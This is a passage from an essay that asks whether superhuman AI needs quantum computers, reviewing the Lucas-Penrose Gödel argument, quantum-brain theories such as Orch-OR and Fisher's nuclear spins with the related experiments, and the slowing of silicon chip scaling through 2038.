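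Lucas allowed that a machine might outdo a person "in nearly all respects" and still have this one weakness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that if he is right, no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as a human. But superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires superiority only in virtually all domains, so a machine with Lucas's weakness could still qualify.

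Turing answered this kind of argument in 1950, before Lucas made it. He granted that every machine fails on some questions, but he replied that people make mistakes too, and that finding a question one machine gets wrong is a "petty triumph" over that machine alone. Lucas responded that defeating one machine is enough, because anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to say which machine it is.

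Lucas's reply does not rebut the point about mistakes. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and a machine that guesses and corrects itself can get around the limit. For example, a program can guess whether another program halts by first answering "runs forever", then running the other program and changing its answer if that program halts. Its answer is always right eventually and stays right, although nobody can tell in general when it has become final.

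The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested machines that provisionally adopt unproved statements and drop them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas objected that such machines still follow rules, so Gödel's method still applies. But that method concerns what a formal system can prove, and no formal system can prove exactly the answers that the self-correcting program settles on.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a different objection in 1960. He argued that a person can prove only that if a machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must know that the machine is consistent, which is unlikely if the machine is very complicated. Lucas acknowledged that there is no absolute proof of consistency.

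### Penrose's version

Penrose set out to close this gap in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He speaks of sound systems, which prove only true statements. In outline, his argument is:

1. Suppose that some formal system F captures every method of proof that human mathematicians could ever accept.
2. Mathematicians know that their methods are sound, so they can know that F is sound.
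3. They can therefore see that F's Gödel sentence is true.
4. F cannot prove that sentence, so F does not capture their methods after all.
5. Every program that produces mathematical statements corresponds to a formal system, so no program captures their methods, and mathematical understanding is not computation.

Penrose considers mathematics only the clearest case of understanding in general. He concludes that the brain does something no computer can even simulate, which is a much stronger claim than saying that computers lack awareness.

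The philosopher David Chalmers attacked the second step in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He accepted for the sake of argument that human reasoning is fundamentally sound despite occasional slips. But he argued that if our reasoning is F, we should expect to be unable to recognise that F is sound when somebody shows it to us. Penrose thought that we could check F's axioms and rules one at a time. Chalmers replied that F might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Logicians can always translate such a program into axioms and rules, but a single rule might be as complicated as the brain itself.

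Near the end of the same chapter, Penrose gave another argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician supposes, "I am F." If so, F is sound because her methods are sound, and so is the larger system F′, which adds this supposition to F. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true. She reached this conclusion using only F and her supposition, so F′ should be able to prove the sentence too. But a sound system of this kind cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so the supposition must be false, whatever F is.

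Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument and thought it much better than earlier ones. He eventually traced the problem to the premise that mathematicians know for certain that they are sound, which leads to a contradiction even without the supposition "I am F". For any reasoner who can do arithmetic, can reason about its own beliefs and is certain that those beliefs are consistent, one can construct a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G".

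G states that the reasoner does not believe G. If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it did not believe G while also knowing that it did, which is a contradiction. The reasoner is certain that it has no contradictory beliefs, so it concludes that it does not believe G. But that conclusion is G itself, so the reasoner now believes G and has contradicted itself. This happens whether or not the reasoner is a computer. Chalmers concluded that people may well be sound but cannot be certain of it, and that Penrose had blamed the wrong assumption.

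Penrose (1996) answered that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner may formally assert only statements of the form "this particular program never halts." "I do not believe G" is not a statement of that form. He imagined an oracle that asserts exactly the true statements of that form, and pointed out that it could privately trust itself without contradiction. He said he had restricted his 1994 argument in the same way, so Chalmers's objection did not apply to it.

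His oracle shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction, but it isn't a computer, and nothing shows that mathematicians resemble it. If their methods amounted to a program, the claim that those methods are consistent would be a claim that a program searching for a contradiction never halts. By Gödel's second theorem, the methods could not prove this. Penrose therefore still needs mathematicians to know for certain that they are sound, when they might only have well-founded confidence that they are.

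Penrose says he means an idealised mathematician. Real mathematicians have trusted systems that turned out to be inconsistent. For example, in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms on which Frege had based arithmetic led to a contradiction, which Frege had not noticed.

Solomon Feferman, a logician at Stanford, found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view. He also listed technical mistakes in Penrose's book, such as the claim that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Feferman's counterexample is ordinary arithmetic with the added axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent even though the added axiom is false. But its Gödel sentence implies that arithmetic is consistent, so adding that sentence produces a contradiction.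 Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that they did not by themselves undermine Penrose's conclusions.

### Why Penrose's argument also excludes quantum computers

Even if Penrose is right, his argument is not a reason to build quantum computers for AI. Deutsch found that his universal quantum computer computes the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine. Although its answers may be random, a classical program can list every statement that a given quantum computer would output with a probability above two-thirds. If every statement on the list is true, Gödel's theorem applies to the list as it does to any other program's output. So if no classical computer can have human mathematical insight, no standard quantum computer can have it either.

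Penrose therefore needs new physics, which, as Feferman notes, would have to be non-computational. On Penrose's account, even a physical process that solved the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do, would not be enough to explain human understanding. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can consult a device for answers it cannot compute, such as whether a program halts. Penrose accepts that Gödel-type arguments apply to these machines too, because there are questions about each kind of oracle machine that machines of that kind cannot settle. Someone who accepts his reasoning about computers could therefore repeat it and conclude that mathematicians are not oracle machines either.

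### Whether superhuman intelligence needs hypercomputation

Some writers expect quantum computers to power an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster until they far surpass people. Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, argue that such an explosion would require machines to compute things no Turing machine can, and also to solve efficiently problems that now take impossibly long. Quantum computers cannot do the first, and they offer large speed-ups only on special problems. Grabowska and Gunia conclude that quantum technologies show no clear path to superintelligence.

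Grabowska and Gunia are right that quantum computers cannot hypercompute. The proposed hypercomputers they review rely on things that no known physical system provides, such as travel into the past, infinitely precise numbers or infinitely many steps in a finite time. But Grabowska and Gunia misreport Deutsch when they write that his principle applies to Turing machines and that examples of random processes quickly disproved it. Deutsch stated the principle for a universal machine of any kind, and he pointed out himself that a Turing machine does not satisfy it exactly.

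The paper also confuses slow problems with impossible ones, most clearly when it discusses factoring. It claims that no machine could factor integers in finite time before Shor published his quantum algorithm in 1994. Any computer can factor a number by trying every divisor up to its square root. For a 2,048-bit number this could take about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, which is hopeless but finite, and much faster classical methods exist. In April 1994, volunteers using about 1,600 ordinary computers finished factoring a 129-digit number.

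The paper also gives Shor's algorithm as an example of computing "beyond the hypercomputational barrier". If that were true, quantum computers would be hypercomputers and the paper's main thesis would be false. Grabowska and Gunia also write that BQP does not overlap with NP, but the yes-or-no form of factoring belongs to both, because a quantum computer can find the factors efficiently and a classical computer can check them by multiplying.

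Their point about hypercomputation still holds after these mistakes are corrected, but it applies to superintelligence only if superintelligence requires hypercomputation. They offer little support for that premise, and acknowledge that researchers who discuss superintelligence usually don't mention hypercomputation. If the premise were true, it would rule out superintelligence on both classical and quantum computers, and if it is false, the inability to hypercompute is not an obstacle for either.

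A machine probably doesn't need hypercomputation to exceed human intelligence, because it only has to outdo people, and people show no sign of hypercomputing. Anyone who could tell whether an arbitrary program halts could settle Goldbach's conjecture by determining whether a program that searches for a counterexample ever halts. Mathematicians worked on the conjecture for more than 280 years after Christian Goldbach proposed it in 1742 without settling it. Running a company or persuading a jury doesn't require exact answers to such questions.

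Uncomputability also applies only to infinite sets of questions. No program can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, but a computer could store the right answers for any finite list of programs. A person answers finitely many questions in a lifetime, so even if Penrose were right about how mathematicians think, some table would reproduce everything a particular mathematician ever wrote. Nobody could compile the table in advance, so this is not a practical way to build an AI. But because such a table could exist, no record of human achievement could by itself prove that a machine must hypercompute to equal it.

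## Whether the brain computes with quantum states

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem does not show that people can do anything a computer cannot, but the brain might still use quantum states. Experiments can test whether it does, and several groups have looked for signs of such states in purified proteins, rodents and people.

Most of these experiments look for a quantum effect in biological material, but finding one would not show that the brain computes with quantum states. For that, something in the brain must hold superpositions, make them interfere and pass the result on to neurons. Even if the brain did all this, AI would need quantum hardware only if the process gave people an ability that classical machines could not achieve another way. For example, biologists suspect that migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect on pairs of electrons. If they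 do, the effect is useful to the bird, but it isn't a computation, and a ship's compass can detect the field without it.

### The Penrose–Hameroff theory

Orch-OR stands for "orchestrated objective reduction". Reduction is another word for the collapse of a superposition into one definite state. Penrose calls it objective because he thinks gravity causes it, whether or not anybody makes a measurement. The microtubules where Hameroff thinks this happens are hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. They form part of a cell's internal scaffolding, and their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. The theory, as Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, and the philosophers Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe it, has these steps:

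1. Each tubulin can take different shapes. An electron in an oily pocket inside the protein influences its shape, and because the electron can be in a superposition, the tubulin can be in two shapes at once.
2. Many tubulins become entangled and act as qubits. Meanwhile a gel of another protein, actin, surrounds the microtubules and shields them.
3. A tubulin in two shapes has its mass in two slightly different arrangements, each of which curves spacetime differently. Penrose proposes that such a superposition is unstable and collapses after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational energy of separating the two arrangements.
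4. The collapse leaves the tubulins in definite shapes and coincides with a moment of conscious experience.
5. The gel turns liquid, which puts the microtubules back in contact with the rest of the cell, and their new state influences how the neuron fires.

Penrose's theory relies on quantum collapse because he thinks its outcome is not computable, which would give the brain the non-computable ability that his Gödel argument requires.

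According to the formula in the third step, a superposition that involves more mass collapses sooner. Hameroff and Penrose originally chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, to match the 40-hertz brain waves that many researchers associate with consciousness. Ma and Wang write that this would require about 20 billion tubulins, the number in a few thousand neurons. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose also proposed collapses after a ten-millionth of a second, which would involve about 10¹⁵ tubulins, a ten-thousandth of the brain's total. A superposition is more likely to survive for such a short time. But perceiving a scene takes more than a million times longer, so they suggested that fast vibrations in the microtubules, at slightly different frequencies, combine into slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do.

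### Fisher's nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher looked for a better place to store a qubit. Some atomic nuclei have spin, a property that makes them behave like tiny magnets, and they are much less sensitive to their surroundings than electrons are. A nucleus with a spin of one half has two levels, so it can serve as a qubit. Nuclei with larger spins also respond to electric fields and lose their superpositions sooner. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019), a review, explains that among the elements essential to life, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-half nuclei.

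Fisher (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, proposed that the brain could compute with the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms. When an enzyme splits a cellular compound containing two phosphorus atoms, the two resulting phosphate ions can have entangled nuclear spins. Phosphate and calcium may then join into clusters called Posner molecules, each with six phosphorus nuclei, and neurons could absorb them. *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition* (2025) describes how the cell would read out the result. The spins affect how a Posner molecule rotates, and therefore how readily two of them bind together. After binding, they break up and release calcium, which prompts the neuron to send a chemical signal. If entangled Posner molecules ended up in different neurons, those neurons could fire in a correlated way.

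Swift, Fisher and Van de Walle (2017) calculated in *Posner molecules* that the cluster would be an ideal environment for long-lasting superpositions. Fisher hopes they could last for seconds or even minutes. Ma and Wang report that later calculations found less symmetrical clusters and much shorter lifetimes, probably less than a second. Nobody has directly observed entangled nuclear spins in a Posner molecule, in a test tube or an animal.

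Ma and Wang also describe an experiment that provided evidence against the idea. Researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by removing calcium from the fluid in their brains, then reversed the effect by injecting calcium. Calcium-43 has a nuclear spin, which should disturb the phosphorus spins beside it, while calcium-40 has none, but both isotopes reversed the effect equally well. Lithium-6 and lithium-7 do affect animals' behaviour differently, as Fisher's proposal would predict, but this might be because lithium-7 is about a sixth heavier.

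### How long a superposition could last

Superpositions of charged particles are short-lived in warm, wet surroundings. When a water molecule bounces off an ion, the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the ion was, and this destroys the ion's superposition much as a measurement would. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how quickly this happens in the brain.

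About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides of its membrane at once, about 10 nanometres apart. A single collision is enough to fix which side an ion is on, and with so many ions the first comes almost immediately. Tegmark calculated that the superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, or 10⁻¹⁹ if he counted only the electrical pull of nearby ions. The brain processes that matter for thought take 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds. Hagan and colleagues accept that superpositions of whole neurons are unlikely, but reply that Orch-OR does not use them.

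The dispute is about microtubules. For these Tegmark considered only the electrical influence of the nearest ion and obtained a lifetime of roughly

τ ≈ 4πε₀a³√(mkT) / (Nq²s),

where a is the distance to the ion, m is its mass, T is the temperature, N is the number of elementary charges in the superposition, q is the size of one such charge and s is the distance between its two positions. The constants ε₀ and k convert the units. With his values the result is 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan and colleagues, who include one of Orch-OR's inventors, changed almost every assumption.

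| Assumption | Tegmark | Hagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What is in superposition | An electrical disturbance at two places along the microtubule | A tubulin protein in two shapes |
| Distance between the two states | At least 24 nanometres, the width of the tube | About a millionth of a nanometre, the size of an atomic nucleus |
| How it acts on nearby ions | As a net charge about a thousand times that of an electron | As a dipole, with positive and negative charges that largely cancel |
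| Effect of the surrounding water and protein | None | Weakens the electrical force tenfold |
| Lifetime | 10⁻¹³ seconds | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ with the actin gel |

The distance between the two states matters most. The lifetime is inversely proportional to it, so changing the distance accounts for about seven of the eight or nine orders of magnitude between the two results without the gel. Hagan and colleagues chose the width of a nucleus because moving nuclei that far already gives most of the gravitational energy in Penrose's formula. But decoherence depends on how far the protein's charges move. Hameroff and Penrose assumed that a change of shape displaces a tubulin's mass by a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. At that distance, the revised formula yields a lifetime of less than a billionth of a second, too short even for the fast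 collapses they proposed in 2014.

The estimate with the gel is even more speculative. It assumes that actin and the ordered water around it keep stray ions hundreds of nanometres away from a bundle of microtubules. Hagan and colleagues also suggest that the cell's energy supply could maintain the superposition, as a laser's power supply maintains its light at room temperature.

They do have a good objection to Tegmark's formula. It implies that superpositions should be shorter-lived at lower temperatures, but in quantum devices they last longer. Their own version has the same fault, as they acknowledge, so it is hard to put much trust in either set of numbers. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber (2004) concluded that Orch-OR is incompatible with decoherence, but that Tegmark had not ruled out every kind of quantum brain.

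Tegmark also argued more generally that if conscious perceptions correspond to patterns of firing neurons, consciousness cannot be a quantum state, because any shielded quantum system would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons. This argument challenges the view that a thought is itself a superposition. It is less of a problem for the idea that a shielded part of the brain does a calculation and then sends the answer to the neurons, since every quantum computer loses its superpositions when somebody reads out the result. The argument does not affect the physicist Henry Stapp's theory of mind. In *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply with the same title as Tegmark's paper, Stapp wrote that his theory depends on strong decoherence and does not involve the effects that quantum computers use.

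### Quantum effects in microtubules

Laboratory work has since found some quantum behaviour in microtubules, though not the kind that Orch-OR requires. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and emits some of the energy as light. When many molecules share the absorbed energy in a coordinated way, they can emit light together faster than any would alone, an effect called superradiance. Babcock and colleagues reported in 2024 that tens of thousands of tryptophans in large microtubule networks show this effect. According to Ma and Wang, the cooperation increased the share of absorbed light that the microtubules re-emitted. The effect occurs at room temperature, contrary to the objection that warm biological material can't show collective quantum effects at all.

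Kalra and colleagues measured how far the absorbed energy travels along a microtubule. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (2026) gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Supporters of Orch-OR see this as evidence that anaesthetics interfere with quantum processes in microtubules. But a single tubulin is about 8 nanometres long, so the energy did not travel the length of one protein even without the drugs. Kalra's team suggested that the drugs work by changing how the material around the tryptophans screens electrical forces.

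*Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* (2026) cites superradiance as support for Orch-OR's assumptions about what microtubules are made of and can do. It proposes testing whether anaesthetics at clinical doses weaken the glow and whether it recovers afterwards. That experiment would be useful, but all these measurements are of electrons excited by ultraviolet light, mostly in material outside a living animal. Orch-OR requires billions of tubulins in a dark skull to be in superpositions of different shapes and to influence one another before the superpositions collapse.

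The theory also requires gravity to cause the collapse, which physicists can test without brain tissue. Neven, Zalcman and colleagues write in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024) that nobody has observed such a collapse in a laboratory and that the first experiments to look for one "have come up short". They cite an underground test that Donadi and colleagues published in 2021. If gravity doesn't cause collapse, Orch-OR has no source for either its conscious moments or its non-computable element, whatever researchers find about the optics of microtubules.

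### Anaesthetics and xenon

Anaesthetics remove consciousness while leaving many other brain functions intact, so they can be used to test theories of consciousness. Anaesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil tend to be stronger, which suggests that they act in oily places in the body. Tubulin has oily pockets, and *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* (2025) explains that in Orch-OR the drugs act there. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetise.

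Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on male rats. They injected some with 0.75 milligrams per kilogram of epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising drug that reaches the brain, and others with only the fluid that carries it. The rats then breathed 4% isoflurane, and the team timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, which makes an animal turn over when it is on its back. The rats given epothilone B took longer.

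A later study in mice found broadly similar effects with other drugs that act on microtubules. Anaesthesia during surgery was also less effective in cancer patients who had received taxanes, a type of chemotherapy that stabilises microtubules. Ma and Wang want larger studies by independent laboratories, registered in advance, before calling the effect established.

Wiest, the last-named author of the rat study, argues in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025) that Orch-OR specifically predicts that anaesthetics act on microtubules. The prediction counts somewhat in the theory's favour, but microtubules also hold neurons in shape and serve as tracks for moving material inside them. Stabilising microtubules could therefore change how a neuron responds to isoflurane through ordinary chemistry, and the rats would still take longer to lose the reflex.

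Experiments with xenon come closer to isolating a quantum property, nuclear spin. Xenon is an anaesthetic, and its isotopes, which differ only in their number of neutrons, are chemically almost identical. Xenon-129 and xenon-131 have nuclear spin, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 do not. For *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li, Lu and colleagues randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different isotope. Because xenon is a weak anaesthetic, the mice also breathed 0.5% isoflurane. Abolishing the righting reflex in half the mice took 15% or 16% xenon when the isotope had no spin, and 22% or 23% when it did.

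Li and colleagues also calculated the doses for xenon alone, which came to about 70% for the isotopes without spin and 99% and 105% for those with spin. An animal at normal pressure cannot breathe more than 100% xenon, so these figures are extrapolations. The team suggested that xenon atoms with spin take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract their own anaesthetic effect.

The difference is hard to explain by mass, since xenon-132 is less than 1% heavier than xenon-131. But nuclear spin can affect chemistry in the brain without the brain using it to compute. In *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021) suggest that xenon's nuclear spin alters a reaction involving two electrons with linked spins, the kind of effect that may guide migrating birds. In *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*,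 Wang and Ozturk (2026) object that nobody has found such electron pairs where xenon acts.

Their own explanation starts from the fact that many biological molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and that such molecules let electrons of one spin through more easily than the other. A xenon nucleus with spin might therefore enter or leave a receptor at a different rate from one without spin. Their simple model of this effect reproduces the reported difference between the isotopes without long-lasting superpositions. Xenon could still work mainly by blocking the NMDA receptor, a protein that passes signals between neurons. *Magnetic field effects in biology* describes this receptor as a known target of the gas.

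All these explanations assume that the result is real. Neven and colleagues point out that about two-thirds of biomedical experiments cannot be reproduced. In 2024 they announced plans to repeat this one on fruit flies and on brain organoids, which are lab-grown clumps of human neural tissue no larger than a pea. In their 2026 essay, Spiropulu and Neven write that isotopes again differ in potency in early, unpublished data. The data do not seem to have appeared in print by early October 2026. Wang and Ozturk wrote in May that any interpretation, including their own, depends on whether the 2018 result can be reproduced.

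### Linking a brain to a quantum computer

Neven's group wants the xenon experiments to show which parts of the brain might contain qubits. Its larger aim is to test a conjecture that removes gravity from Penrose's theory and says a conscious moment occurs when a superposition forms instead of when it collapses. One reason for changing the timing is that entangled particles can be far apart. If a collapse produced an experience in all of them, measuring one particle would instantly cause an experience at the location of another, which would allow faster-than-light messages. The group also proposes that entangled parts of the brain share a single experience, which would solve the binding problem that led Pearce to his theory.

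Their decisive test would connect a person's brain to a quantum computer closely enough for the two to become entangled. If it takes N numbers to describe the brain's quantum state and M to describe the computer's, it takes N × M to describe the combined state. The group predicts that the person would report a richer experience than without the link. Existing brain implants cannot carry entanglement, so the group suggests first trying an easier experiment, in which researchers would attach two qubits to a biological sample, such as a microtubule or an organoid, with no direct connection between the qubits. If the qubits became entangled, the sample must have carried the entanglement and could not be purely classical.

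Success in the easier experiment would show only that the sample can transmit a quantum state, not that a brain uses one. In the experiment that links to a person, someone with a new device attached to their brain might report richer experiences even if the entanglement had no effect, so the experimenters would need to switch the entanglement on and off without the person knowing.

Neven and colleagues also argue that quantum processes give organisms the freedom to choose. They observe that what keeps an animal alive usually feels good and what harms it feels bad. They think evolution could have produced this match only if feelings influence behaviour, which they consider impossible in a machine that follows fixed rules. But the brain activity that accompanies pain might itself make an animal pull away from a fire. Natural selection could then favour that activity in a classical brain.

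Neven and colleagues do not claim that intelligence needs quantum hardware. They write that "Turing machines have become intelligent but may never become conscious".

### Whether a quantum brain would have an advantage

There is much less evidence for quantum computation in the brain than for quantum effects in biological material. The most direct claim comes from Kerskens and Pérez, who reported in 2022 that a specialized MRI scan had detected signals in time with the heartbeat of people who were awake. They interpreted the signals as a sign of entangled nuclear spins and suggested that the brain may compute with these spins. Critics replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals. Ma and Wang found no published confirmation by an independent group.

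Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that changing the vibrations of microtubules in cultured neurons alters how the neurons fire. That would give microtubules a role in signalling, which is part of what Orch-OR requires, but vibrations can be entirely classical. *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* (2017) works out what calculations Posner molecules could perform in principle under Fisher's proposal. It sometimes assumes complete control over the atoms and molecules, which a cell would have to achieve by itself. Nobody has demonstrated even a simple quantum algorithm running in a neuron.

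Even if the brain runs standard quantum algorithms, classical computers can simulate them. Quantum hardware would therefore be a practical requirement at most, and only if people succeed at some mental task because of a quantum speed-up that classical methods can't compensate for. There is little sign of such a task among the things people do well. The brain might use quantum effects to recognise faces or recall memories, but classical programs already do versions of those jobs by other methods. Neven and colleagues mention that Fisher's phosphorus spins might give the brain algorithmic advantages, but they don't identify a mental task that would benefit.

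## Whether silicon chips will stop improving too soon

Even if the brain doesn't compute with quantum states, quantum hardware could still be a practical requirement if ordinary chips stop improving too early. The argument has five steps:

1. AI gets better mainly by using more computation.
2. The extra computation comes from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.
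3. Transistors are nearly as small as atoms, so the doubling must soon stop.
4. Only quantum computers can keep computing power growing after that.
5. Classical AI will therefore stall before it exceeds human intelligence.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes growth in computation as a major driver of progress in AI, although better algorithms have also contributed. Transistors are getting harder to shrink, but Moore's law accounts for only a small part of the recent growth in AI computing, and quantum computers would not replace the gains that came from shrinking transistors.

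### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran the research laboratory at the chipmaker Fairchild, graphed the number of components on a chip. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, points out that the graph had only four real data points, which showed the number doubling every year from 8 in 1962 to 64 in 1965. Moore extended the line and correctly predicted that the number would double every year for ten years. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years, and the industry stayed close to that for decades.

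To fit twice as many components into the same area, engineers have to shrink the length and width of each one to about 71% of their previous size. Brooks explains that they could do this so many times because a digital circuit only has to register whether a signal is present, much as a pile of sand is still visibly a pile after someone removes half of it. The halving has to stop when only one grain is left. Brooks thinks chips have reached that point, and he declares Moore's law over.

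For a long time, which TechInsights calls a "golden age", shrinking a transistor was enough to make it faster and reduce its power use. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. If a chipmaker reduces every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, to 70%, its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt) also falls to 70%. The energy of each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about 34%. The smaller transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often, so its power falls to about half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

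Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor is a switch that a voltage on its gate turns on and off, but a little current leaks through even when it is off. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) explains that, at room temperature, the gate voltage must change by at least 60 millivolts to change this current tenfold. (CMOS is the standard design for silicon chips.) Reducing the margin between on and off by 60 millivolts therefore increases the leakage about tenfold. Chips still run at around 0.7 volts. When the voltage stopped falling, denser chips became hotter, so manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

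### Why "2 nm" is not a length

Chipmakers call each generation of their technology a node and give it a name such as "7 nm" or "2 nm". One nanometre is about the width of five silicon atoms, so the names suggest that transistors can hardly shrink any further. *The Node Is Nonsense*, a 2020 IEEE Spectrum article by Samuel K. Moore, explains that the names once matched two real dimensions that happened to be about equal, the length of the gate and half the spacing between the closest wires.

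Gate length and wire half-spacing began to diverge in the mid-1990s. Transistors of the "130 nm" generation had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's "22 nm" transistors of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates and a 40-nanometre wire half-spacing. EDACafe (2020) attributes the change in naming to marketing pressure. The names also aren't comparable between companies. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* notes that Intel's "10 nm" chips are about as dense as the "7 nm" chips of its rivals TSMC and Samsung.

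In 2020 an industry roadmap put the distance from one gate to the next at 48 nanometres for the coming "5 nm" chips. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with all the leading chipmakers, now gives the same distance for "2 nm" chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Actual products differ from these figures by a few nanometres. Forty-eight nanometres spans nearly 90 repeats of silicon's crystal pattern, so a whole transistor is still far larger than an atom. Some of its parts are much closer to the size of an atom. The upright silicon fins that carried the current in Intel's 2011 transistors were only 8 nanometres wide.

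### What limits shrinking

As a transistor gets shorter, its gate controls the current less well and more current leaks. Quantum tunnelling adds to the leakage. An electron can sometimes cross a barrier that it does not have enough energy to climb, and the chance of this rises steeply as the barrier gets thinner. In a small enough transistor, electrons tunnel through the insulation under the gate, and in an even smaller one they also tunnel straight from one end of the transistor to the other.

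Leakage once looked likely to stop progress much earlier. Ho and colleagues report that leakage power rose from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1,000-nanometre features to about 10% in chips with 100-nanometre features. In the early 2000s, the industry's forecasters expected leakage to exceed all other power use by the end of the decade. Engineers avoided this by changing the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around three sides of an upright fin and can shut off the current much more completely. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors. If they were flat transistors of an older type, leakage would use about 520 watts of the chip's 700-watt budget, compared with about a hundredth of a watt at the leakage measured in good FinFETs.

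Heat and cost are harder to avoid. Imec expects chipmakers to stack transistors in two layers, but this produces more heat in the same area, and the lower layer is harder to cool. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel says that a new advanced factory costs more than $10 billion and that the cost of each transistor has begun to rise in the most advanced chips. He concludes that only products that sell in large numbers or need the highest performance can justify using these chips.

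The light that prints patterns on a chip sets another limit. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A newer version, called High-NA, can print finer details, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, plans to do without it until at least 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) quotes a TSMC executive calling the machines "very, very expensive".

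### The manufacturing roadmap to 2038

Imec's roadmap gives real dimensions as well as names. The "A" in the names stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so "A14", which follows "2 nm", is nominally 1.4 nanometres. Logic chips are made of standard blocks called cells. Multiplying the gate spacing by the cell height gives a rough measure of the area a circuit needs. The last column is based on this measure.

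| Generation | Expected year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density compared with "2 nm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | In production | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

The gate spacing barely changes after 2030. Most of the later gains come from shorter cells, which imec expects to achieve by stacking the two types of transistor in a circuit, an arrangement called a CFET, instead of placing them side by side. Density rises by a factor of about 3.2 in 12 years, which is a doubling roughly every seven years. Doubling every two years would have given a factor of 64. Kressel reports a similar industry forecast of one doubling in ten years.

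Manufacturers also plan small improvements. TSMC expects to mass-produce A14 chips in the second half of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026) reports that they will be 14% faster than the company's improved "2 nm" chips at the same power, or use 23% less power at the same speed, and fit 23% more logic in a given area. TSMC (2026) has announced two successors for 2029, one of which, A13, reduces the area by only another 6%. In July, the company's chief executive said that a new generation now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high-volume production (TrendForce, *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target*, 2026).

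In June, IBM (2026) announced a "0.7 nm" chip with stacked transistors. It holds nearly 100 billion transistors in the area of a fingernail, which The Next Web (2026) describes as close to twice the density of the "2 nm" chip IBM showed in 2021. That is almost one doubling in five years, and the new chip is still a laboratory result. The evidence supports the claim that Moore's law, meaning a doubling every two years, has ended. But engineers expect slow progress to continue into the late 2030s and have not predicted when it will stop.

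### A forecast that progress would slow to a crawl

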